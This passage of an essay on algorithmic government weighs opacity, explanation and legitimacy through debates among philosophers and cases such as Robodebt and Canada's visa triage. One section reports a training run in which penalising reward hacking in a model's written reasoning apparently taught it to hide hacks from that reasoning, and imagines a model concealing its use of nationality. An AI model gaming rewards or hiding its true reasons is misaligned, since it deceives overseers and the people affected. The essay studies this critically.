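This last step is the weakest. The two cases differ in who decides, though Chomanski says they do not differ in other respects. The Oona with the knack is still the judge, and if her hunches go wrong, her subjects know whom to blame. The Oona who always yields has handed her office to the sage, who has no right to it. Estlund's question, "what makes you boss?", applies to the sage in a way it doesn't to an experienced judge. This is easy to miss because the story is set in a monarchy, where nobody chose Oona either.

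Much also depends on what auditors can check. A tax agency can compare a model's selections with the tax it later recovers, but a court usually has no independent way of finding out who was guilty. For real systems, Chomanski cites experiments in which people predicted better with machine advice than without it, and a review that found statistical tools more accurate than professionals, even when the professionals had the tools to help them. But Dressel and Farid found in 2018 that COMPAS, a program American courts use to predict reoffending, was no more accurate than a random sample of non-experts. Lin and colleagues replicated this result in 2020, but found that machines were more accurate than people under conditions more like those of a real court. Chomanski also assumes that the gain in accuracy does not come with more bias, though much of the debate about such programs is over bias.

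### The double standard

Chomanski argues that real judges never gave people much access to their reasons, in reply to the possible objection that Oona's subjects lose this access when she follows unexplained advice. In a 2010 review of studies of judicial decisions, Goodman-Delahunty and Sporer found that the reasons judges give for their sentences do not reliably indicate what influences them. In one study of bail, judges mentioned a complex set of factors, including the defendant's ties to the community, but in practice followed the prosecutor's recommendation. John Zerilli and colleagues had raised a similar point in 2019, asking whether people apply a double standard when they demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans.

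The charge is fair against anyone who would ban a program because nobody can see how it reaches its results, and then give the decision to a judge whose reasoning is equally hidden. It is less successful as a justification for adding more opacity. If judges' stated reasons conceal the influence of prosecutors, that is a good argument for reforming bail hearings. Stated reasons are also useful even when they are insincere. A defendant detained for having no local ties can bring his landlord and his employer to the appeal, and the appeal court can reverse the decision without knowing the judge's real motives. A bare risk score gives him no such reason to rebut.

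Seth Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations*, makes the related reply that officials can explain a decision by showing what procedure they followed, what evidence they used and who authorised them, without analysing their private motives. Lazar thinks that algorithmic systems could in principle meet the same demand, so the need for explanation is no argument for always keeping the human judge. Software even has an advantage over a judge, since researchers can rerun a case with one fact changed. But it also concentrates power. Lazar points out that the head of the company behind COMPAS could affect bail decisions in dozens of jurisdictions by telling engineers to adopt a different understanding of fairness, whereas a hungry judge affects one courtroom.

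### Whether good outcomes can make up for opacity

Chomanski ends by suggesting that people judge algocracy by its outcomes. Most citizens know little about how their government makes decisions, with or without algorithms, so perhaps they have little to lose. This overlooks the difference between not knowing and being unable to find out. The restaurant owner had no reason to learn how the agency chooses whom to audit until its letter arrived. Now she does, and she could learn more from an interpretable model than from an opaque one.

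Chomanski believes Danaher agrees with him, and quotes Danaher's passage on how algorithms could help understaffed revenue agencies. But in that passage Danaher says only that people may be well advised to defer to an algocratic system *if* they want better outcomes, which leaves open how much outcomes should count.

Danaher's normative premise, read literally, is in tension with his mixed view, which lets results count toward legitimacy. Chomanski's weak condition removes this tension because it no longer requires comprehension. But an accurate enough audit program could then be legitimate even if the owner could learn nothing about why it selected her, a conclusion Danaher rejects.

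A threshold would fit more of what Danaher says. People would need some minimum understanding, at least enough for the owner to dispute what counted against her, and no amount of extra revenue could make up for its absence. Above that minimum, a government could trade further detail for accuracy. This would explain why Danaher rejects bare assurances that a system works but concedes that people don't need an extremely fine-grained understanding. He does not put the view this way, and he would still have to say where the minimum lies.

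Lazar gives outcomes a different role. He holds that power must serve justified aims, follow proper procedures and be held by people with the right to exercise it, but that a sufficiently important aim can override failures in the other two. Suppose a government uses an opaque model to decide which towns to evacuate before a flood. On Lazar's view, the order might be permissible without being legitimate. In that case, the government should look for an explainable model before the next flood, whereas it could keep using the opaque one if good results made the order legitimate.

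Lazar is less persuaded by the common claim that accuracy matters more than explanation. Patients sensibly prefer a treatment that works to one that doctors can explain, but researchers can test treatments in randomised trials, and patients in a good health system have reason to trust doctors, whose interests align with theirs. He thinks these conditions are often missing when governments and companies make predictions about people.

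### Whether an algorithm can violate a duty

Mikhail Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, argues that opacity delegitimises government only by leading to violations of the public's rights and of obligations towards the public. For example, a minister who refuses to say why inspectors chose a restaurant to audit fails to answer for her department and stops the owner from contesting the audit.

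Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense, so opacity does not make them illegitimate as it would a minister. Similarly, a storm that closes a restaurant without explanation wrongs nobody, because storms have no duties. Volkov concludes that standards developed for human government apply with less force to rule by algorithm, and that philosophers who think such rule illegitimate need new grounds for saying so. He does not infer that it is legitimate.

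The claim about what follows from opacity helps sort cases. An opaque program that balances an electricity grid may violate nobody's rights, while one that chooses whom to prosecute probably does. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) still treats opacity as a defect of legitimacy in itself, but the damage it describes is also an effect of opacity, namely that people who can't tell why a system acted will see even accurate outcomes as arbitrary.

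The claim that algorithms have no duties has less force against the systems Danaher describes, which operate inside ordinary bureaucracies. A legislature authorises the audit program, an agency buys it and officials send out the bills. The state owes the owner a hearing whether or not it used software. *The contractual vacuum*, an article on how governments buy AI, finds that a public authority that outsources keeps formal responsibility for its decisions but no longer holds the facts needed to justify them. Courts have held authorities to that responsibility. The District Court of The Hague ruled that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to private life because it was not transparent or foreseeable enough, and the UK Court of Appeal found a police force's use of facial recognition unlawful.

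Officials fail in their duty when they adopt a model they don't understand and so cannot explain, because they could have declined to use it. This argument is weaker when officials have less control. If a government inherited a system that none of its members had chosen and nobody could switch off, it would be hard to say who had failed in a duty, and Volkov's problem would be real.

### Blind deference and collective achievement

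Some democratic theorists think people lose more than comprehension. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2019), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues that citizens govern themselves when they can, on reflection, endorse the laws they must obey as at least reasonable. They can defer to other people and still govern themselves if they can reflect on the decisions and contest them. Lafont criticises practices that ask for blind deference, which denies citizens this opportunity, whether they are asked to defer to majorities, experts or randomly selected assemblies. An extension of her account adds the "algocratic shortcut", in which a government skips public deliberation because software supposedly gives better and less biased answers.

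On this view, a simple, published scoring rule could be objectionable if an agency introduced it without debate and gave nobody a way to challenge it. An opaque program might be less objectionable if a parliament had debated it, approved it for a year and could end it. Robert Goodin replied to Lafont that blind deference is not always unacceptable and that its degree matters. That seems right for a tax agency, since no public could deliberate about every rule for selecting audits. The losses can also be very small. Few residents will mind having one fewer reason to contact the council if sensors report broken street lights.

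Sean Donahue's objection would apply even to a system that everyone understood. In *AI Rule and a Fundamental Objection to Epistocracy*, Donahue accepts that common objections to rule by those who know best may not apply to AI. But he argues that such rule would deny peoples the opportunity for collective moral achievement. For example, a country that abolishes child labour through public debate achieves something that it would not achieve if a machine imposed the same law.

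This objection is strongest for major legislation and barely applies to audits. It also has to be weighed against the interests of people who suffer while the public decides, such as a child working in a mine, who has little reason to care whether her fellow citizens reach the right answer unaided.

### Who is owed an explanation

Danaher thinks the state owes the restaurant owner an account that she can dispute, whereas Lazar thinks it owes explanations primarily to the political community, which authorises officials to exercise power and whose members' equality is at stake. His "publicity requirement" is that reasonably competent citizens must be able to determine whether officials have the right to exercise power and are exercising it properly. He imagines a town that uses a secret computer lottery to appoint 1,000 litter constables and keeps no record of the choice. A constable who orders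 you to pick up rubbish cannot show that she has any authority over you. Lazar concludes that the town tried to give the constables authority and failed.

An agency therefore need not explain every decision, as long as it can explain its system when the community asks. Lazar would require it to show what rules the system applies, what data it learned from, whether a small change in the data would reverse a decision, and which people were responsible. This information can expose serious faults, such as the improper income-averaging rule in Australia's Robodebt scandal, without anyone tracing each calculation. If publicity would let people game a system, officials could explain it to elected representatives instead. This would suit a tax agency, but it leaves the owner relying on others to protect her. Lazar accepts that the owner will often have no valid complaint if the decision in her case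 was justified.

Matthias Brinkmann (2023), in *The Intransparency of Political Legitimacy*, denies that people of average ability can always find out whether an exercise of power is legitimate. One of his reasons is that injustice can defeat legitimacy, and people may be unable to detect the injustice. Lazar can reply that he asks only for visible procedures and proper authority, and treats the justice of the aims separately. But then citizens might find every procedure in order and still miss an injustice.

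Zeynep Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, gives a case in which good procedure was not enough. When the pandemic forced the cancellation of A-levels, the exams British students take at the end of school, the government predicted grades with an algorithm that used each school's past results and the students' ranking within the school. Almost 40% of students received lower grades than they expected, and the grades of good students at large state schools were reduced the most. The algorithm had proper authorisation, followed rules and did not discriminate by age, race, sex or religion, so Pamuk thinks it met Lazar's criteria. The public condemned it anyway, because it favoured private schools over state schools. The head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

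Pamuk argues that officials owe the public a "system-level justification". They must say what they want the system to achieve, how they trade one kind of error against another and who gains or loses, and they must defend these choices by standards that citizens themselves settle through politics. Reuben Binns had already argued in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* that decision-makers should have to state their goals for each system, since legislators cannot anticipate how it will evolve. Pamuk objects that Binns appeals to values nobody could reasonably reject, and that this leaves too little room for ordinary political disagreement.

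She is wary of the "what if" explanations that the CJEU suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case. If the tax agency tells the owner that higher takings would have spared her an audit, she has to take the agency's word for it. Chomanski likewise notes that checking such an explanation requires technical skill. The stakes are higher in child protection, where a program might tell parents that they could keep their child if they stopped drinking or moved house. They would have little choice but to obey, whether or not the advice made sense to them.

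Publishing technical details does not satisfy Pamuk either, because the public needs experts to interpret them, and those experts often work for the companies that built the system. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania released much of its data on a tool that scores reports of child maltreatment and invited outside evaluations. Researchers disagreed about whether the tool was biased, and Pamuk finds that county officials never justified their goals in a forum that could reach the families most affected.

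A system-level justification avoids part of Danaher's difficulty, because officials can defend a goal and report the results without following every calculation. They would still need to test whether the model serves that goal. The owner would learn why the agency audits restaurants like hers but not why it chose her, so she has reason to want the individual explanation too, despite its faults. The A-levels case was unusually easy for the public to scrutinize, because the algorithm did not use machine learning and students could compare their grades with the ones they had expected. Restaurant owners have no expected number of audits to compare, so unfair selection could go unnoticed until somebody published the totals.

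### What people perceive as legitimate

Pamuk lets politics determine which justifications succeed, so it matters what people accept. In *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Christoph Engel (2026) describes a laboratory experiment he and his colleagues ran on this question. It involved no AI. Participants earned a fixed income from a tedious task and were supposed to pay 30% of it in tax to organisations from a list of ten. A random draw chose the recipient by default, but participants could give up a small part of their income to influence where the money went. Under one rule, the most popular organisation received all the money. Under another, the three most popular shared it, and under a third, an organisation's share grew with its votes.

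The more influence a rule gave participants, the more they would pay for it and the better they complied with the tax. Most of them also believed, correctly, that other people would choose organisations they found acceptable, and Engel and his colleagues concluded that participants wanted influence as a way to send the money where they wanted it to go, rather than for its own sake. The inference is plausible but not conclusive, since someone can want both a good result and a say in it.

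Even conclusive experiments on public attitudes would not answer Danaher's question, which is whether a government has the right to coerce. Engel distinguishes legitimacy as a descriptive matter, which in practice depends on what citizens believe, from legitimacy as the ground of a duty to obey. If experiments showed that people cared only about results, they might be happy with an audit program that provided no explanations, but the program could still lack legitimacy in Danaher's sense. Public anger would not prove a system illegitimate either, because people can be wrong about how it works.

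## Government algorithms, AI governance and human disempowerment up to 2026

### Robodebt and income averaging

An angry public is sometimes right about how a system works. Between 2015 and 2019, under a scheme known as Robodebt, the Australian government demanded welfare payments back from people who had supposedly earned more than they reported. Many of the people it targeted worked out for themselves what the scheme was doing wrong.

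Welfare payments in Australia depend on a person's income in each fortnight. Robodebt took someone's annual income from the tax office, spread it evenly over 26 fortnights and compared the result with what the person had reported. Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half a year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her A$26,000 averages A$1,000 a fortnight, so she would appear to have concealed A$1,000 in every fortnight she was on benefits. Unless she replied with payslips, which might be years old, the department could demand money back based on the average. Officials had compared tax and welfare records long before Robodebt, but they used to ask employers for the missing details instead of leaving recipients to provide them.

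The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government agencies, found in 2017 that the scheme fell short on transparency and fairness. It continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in a Federal Court case that an average alone could not establish a debt. In 2021 Justice Bernard Murphy approved a class action settlement worth roughly A$1.2 billion, most of it in refunds and cancelled debts. He said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2023 a Royal Commission called the scheme "neither fair nor legal", and the evidence it uncovered led to a second settlement.

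A court approved the second robodebt settlement in June 2026. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. About 125,000 people are due compensation, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*. In September Parliament passed the *Knox Class Action (Facilitation) Bill 2026* (OPAX, 2026) to stop the payments from counting as income and so reducing people's benefits.

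Robodebt's method was much easier to understand than a neural network. It divided a person's annual income from tax records by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income, which could be wrong for casual workers because their earnings vary. Of Danaher's three causes of opacity, only secrecy played much of a part. The department's letters explained poorly how it would use the tax figures, and the government did not disclose legal advice from 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the law.

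Even people who understood the averaging rule and had the authority to reject it could not stop the government from using it. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, decided in several cases that averaging a person's income did not prove they owed a debt. The government could have appealed to a higher level of the tribunal, which publishes its decisions. Instead, it accepted Carney's rulings in those cases and kept averaging other people's income.

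Requiring the system to be comprehensible would not have prevented Robodebt, but people's ability to understand it probably helped to end it. Campaigners collected cases under the slogan #NotMyDebt, and a lawyer or journalist could check each one with a calculator. If the department had used a learned model that made similar mistakes in a less regular pattern, each victim would have had a puzzling bill and little reason to connect it with anyone else's. Robodebt does not refute Danaher's normative premise, which makes comprehension necessary for legitimacy but not sufficient.

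### Canada's visa triage

Canada's immigration department has published much more about one of its systems, which sorts visitor visa applications made from abroad. In *Is This Not Enough?* (2026), Das, Ahmed and colleagues compared this official account with what applicants told one another on Reddit.

According to the official documents, the model is a decision tree, a branching series of tests that a specialist can read from top to bottom. Government reviewers suggested trying neural networks and other complex models, but the department kept decision trees because it could explain them. The system can find that a routine applicant meets the eligibility rules, but it cannot refuse anyone. An officer still checks whether the applicant is admissible to Canada. Officers decide the remaining cases, and the department does not show them the system's rules or its analysis.

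The department also completed a standard questionnaire, which rated the system as having a moderate impact overall and "little to no impact" on rights and freedoms. Only nine of the 65 questions about risk asked for a long answer. The published form gives little detail about which features of an application the model uses, and many of the documents it refers to, including those on bias testing, are not public.

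Applicants saw almost none of this. One Reddit user described a friend who needed a transit visa for a four-hour layover and had reported C$1,500 for his stay. The refusal letter said his finances were "insufficient to support the stated purpose of travel". The user asked, "Is this not enough?" Others answered such questions by suggesting that applicants show property or a letter from an employer. Das and colleagues conclude that the system is interpretable to the institutions that audit it but not to the people it affects, as one would expect from Danaher's footnote about specialists.

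The evidence is limited. Das and colleagues collected 3,227 posts, but only about 5% were in the groups specifically about visitor visas, and people who post about visas may be unusually worried or unlucky. A more serious problem is that the software doesn't refuse anyone. An officer wrote the letter about the layover, or at least chose the standard wording. Some of the opacity that applicants complain about therefore comes from the human part of the process, as Chomanski would point out. The software might still affect how long people wait, and many of the posts express distress about waiting, including one from a woman who wanted her parents with her when she gave birth. But the posts can't show how much of any delay the triage caused.

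Safeguards against automation bias can conflict with duties to explain. Hiding the system's analysis from officers prevents them from deferring to its recommendation, but it also means that the officer handling a case cannot tell the applicant why the system routed it to her.

Das and colleagues suggest that secrecy also makes more work for the department, because applicants who have to guess at the criteria may tailor or misrepresent their circumstances to fit, leaving officers with more to verify. Applicants with typical cases also get better advice from strangers than those with unusual ones.

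### Systems that explain themselves

A language model could have answered the question about the layover. It could tell the applicant in his own language which figure was too low, and answer his follow-up questions. Governments have reasons to adopt such models for other work too. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) argues that even current models can help American agencies make regulations, and lists transparency and public participation among the values at stake. A language model will also produce, on request, the plain-language explanation that Zarsky's non-interpretable systems lack.

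The explanation may leave out what drove the decision. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, described a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) to the reasoning that a model wrote out before answering. According to Google's safety card for the model, quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms related to hacking became 61% rarer in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in the solutions became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably taught the model to stop mentioning hacks.

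This was a small run, separate from any model Google released, and even at the end most of the hacks still appeared in the reasoning. Written reasoning is still useful evidence. But a government could create the same pressure without meaning to. If an immigration department rewarded a model for explanations that survive an appeal, the model might learn to leave nationality out of its explanations while still using it in its decisions. Tools that read a model's internal states may eventually detect this, but they are not yet reliable enough for courts to rely on.

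In the meantime, a court can judge whether the explanation justifies the decision without relying on it as an accurate account of how the model reached it. If the letter says that a four-hour layover requires C$3,000, the applicant can dispute the figure and a judge can find it absurd. Reviewing explanations this way does not reveal bias that shows only across many cases. To find that bias, the department has to rerun applications with the nationality changed and compare the results, and someone outside the department has to be able to check that it did.

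### When a state needs its people less

An applicant can win an argument only if the government has some reason to listen. *Freedom in an Age of Algocracy*, a later work by Danaher, moves towards this problem. It considers both freedom as non-interference, which means that nobody obstructs your choices, and freedom as non-domination, which means that nobody has the power to obstruct them at will. An audit program might rarely interfere with honest restaurant owners, but the agency still dominates them if it can change the criteria whenever it likes and they can't find out. But the same program could free an owner from an inspector with a grudge.

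In *The rise of the robots and the crisis of moral patiency* (2019), Danaher raises the broader fear that as machines do more for people, people will become less able and less willing to act as moral agents, who can act responsibly. They would remain moral patients, whose interests count, but would end up mainly receiving what machines provide. This could happen even if the machines were neither hostile nor especially intelligent. Danaher thinks it would undermine liberal democracy, which assumes that citizens take responsibility for what they do.

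The argument that delegating tasks to software reduces human agency needs an account of which activities matter. Someone who lets software fill in her tax return may spend the evening at a council meeting, in which case delegation has made her more of an agent. The worry is stronger if people also delegate their civic participation to software.

In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues focus more on what institutions need from people than on how people themselves change. States have served their citizens partly because citizens can vote and protest, but also because states depend on them. A government funded by income tax has reason to keep people healthy and employed. It also needs soldiers and clerks, who can refuse to do their jobs. If AI does most of the work, the government can raise its revenue from the companies that own the AI, and automate its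 offices and security forces. Elections might continue, but citizens would have less leverage to back up their votes. Kulveit and colleagues expect similar changes in the economy and in culture, each making the others harder to resist. For instance, companies that no longer need workers could use their wealth to shape the law. Competition could be enough to bring this about without any AI system seizing power, because a state or company that kept people in these roles might fall behind those that didn't.

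The closest existing case is a state funded by oil. Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to go with less democratic government. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo, using much longer histories of individual countries, found in 2011 that it did not generally make regimes more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one. Pensioners also fit the theory poorly. Most do no paid work, but governments in rich democracies treat them fairly well because they vote.

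Kulveit and colleagues can reasonably answer that pensioners' votes count because other people would refuse to cooperate with a government that ignored the result, and that oil states still need police and civil servants. No known state has been able to do without human cooperation altogether. The mechanism is plausible, but history provides little evidence about how strong it would be.

Danaher's 2016 claim concerns the legitimacy of particular coercive decisions, so it is narrower than *Gradual Disempowerment*, which is about influence over institutions as a whole. A state could publish every rule it uses, in language anyone could follow, and still have no reason to change a rule that people hated. A government might also use an opaque audit model while depending completely on its taxpayers, who could vote it out.

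Good outcomes also matter differently in the two arguments. If an opaque system could guarantee excellent decisions for ever, Danaher would still object that it gave citizens nothing to scrutinise or dispute, though on his mixed view the results would count in its favour. For Kulveit and colleagues, the guarantee would remove much of the danger, because their concern is that no such guarantee exists. People whom a government treats well but does not need depend on its goodwill. Volkov's objection about duties would also be hardest to answer in such a state.

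### Officials as a brake on power

In *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance*, published in The Regulatory Review in December 2025, legal scholar Michael Livermore argues that liberal democracies depend on friction. Officials argue with their superiors, demand reasons and delay orders they oppose, which slows down even an elected government that wants to do something rash or tyrannical. Livermore uses the word "algocracy" only for systems in which algorithms support institutions where people can still resist in these ways. Where they no longer can, he calls the result an "algoarchy", in which a few people hold greatly increased power.

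Livermore's example is Albania, which plans to let an AI avatar award government contracts worth more than a billion dollars a year. Corruption is a recognised problem there, and he accepts that automation may be defensible. But he points out that contracts also help new communities gain a foothold in politics, and an algorithm might not distinguish this from nepotism. People might not always distinguish them either, and a corrupt official will claim to be helping a new community.

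Better algorithms would not remove Livermore's worry, and might make it worse, because the pressure to use them would grow. He goes further than Danaher, whose objection would weaken if the systems became understandable. Livermore overstates his case when he says that an algorithm will always obey, since AI companies train their models to refuse some requests. But whoever controls the training decides what the model refuses, and a government could ask for a version that refuses less.

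Robodebt is a harder case for him. Human officials ran the departments responsible, and some of them knew of the legal advice, yet the scheme lasted for years. Resistance by officials can also protect injustice, as when local officials in the American South obstructed desegregation. Officials provide only a chance of resistance, which depends on whether they are secure enough and willing to resist.

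In *AI as Social Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) doubt that AI could replace bureaucracy entirely. They see both as ways of managing a society too large for anyone to know in detail, and both lose information by simplifying. Many of the frustrations of bureaucracy come from conflicting demands, such as speed and fairness, that can't be measured on a common scale. A more capable model could process applications faster, but it would not provide a common scale for weighing those demands. Farrell and Shalizi expect mixtures of bureaucracy and AI, with more political conflict.

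This counts against the idea of a post-human bureaucracy, but much less against *Gradual Disempowerment*, whose argument only requires that governments come to need fewer people. Ministers, contractors and rival software teams could keep fighting over what an agency should do without the public taking part.

Farrell and Shalizi also give an example in which comprehension matters. Nineteenth-century grain traders in Chicago sorted wheat into broad grades so that buyers did not have to inspect it. The owners of the grain elevators learned to mix good wheat with worse until it just qualified for a higher grade. Farmers felt cheated but had trouble organising against a technical scheme whose unfairness was hard to explain. Farrell and Shalizi think citizens may have the same trouble saying what AI is doing to them. The victims of Robodebt had less of this trouble because they could describe the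 wrong in a sentence. If people need to understand a harm in order to organise against it, opacity weakens their influence as well as the legitimacy of the decision.

### What human control would have to include

On November 30, 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office set out plans for a "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its 2027 G20 presidency. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

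Governments would have to do more to provide disclosure and independent checks than to have a person sign off each decision. But Burnham warned about AI that improves itself without human direction, and "human control" in that sense leaves largely open which humans have control. A minister and a dozen engineers with complete command of an automated welfare system would meet that standard, and so would the algoarchy that Livermore fears. Livermore would require institutions where disagreement is common, and he dismisses "isolated workers in cubicles clicking 'approve'" as control in form only.

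Rules for particular agencies are more specific. Canada already requires peer review, quarterly reviews, a human override and a means of recourse for systems with the same rating as its visa triage system. Das and colleagues want the assessments of such systems to consider applicants' experience and give applicants information they can act on. The EU's postponed oversight rules will also require more than a person's formal sign-off.

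Australia's Royal Commission recommended that agencies explain their automated decisions in plain language, give people a clear way to have them reviewed, and open their business rules and algorithms to independent experts. It also asked the government to consider a body with power to monitor and audit such systems. Outside experts who saw the averaging rule in 2016 would have spotted the error quickly, as Carney did, but his rulings bound the government only in the cases before him. An auditor would need the power to suspend a system for everyone, or at least to publish its findings and force the minister to answer them.
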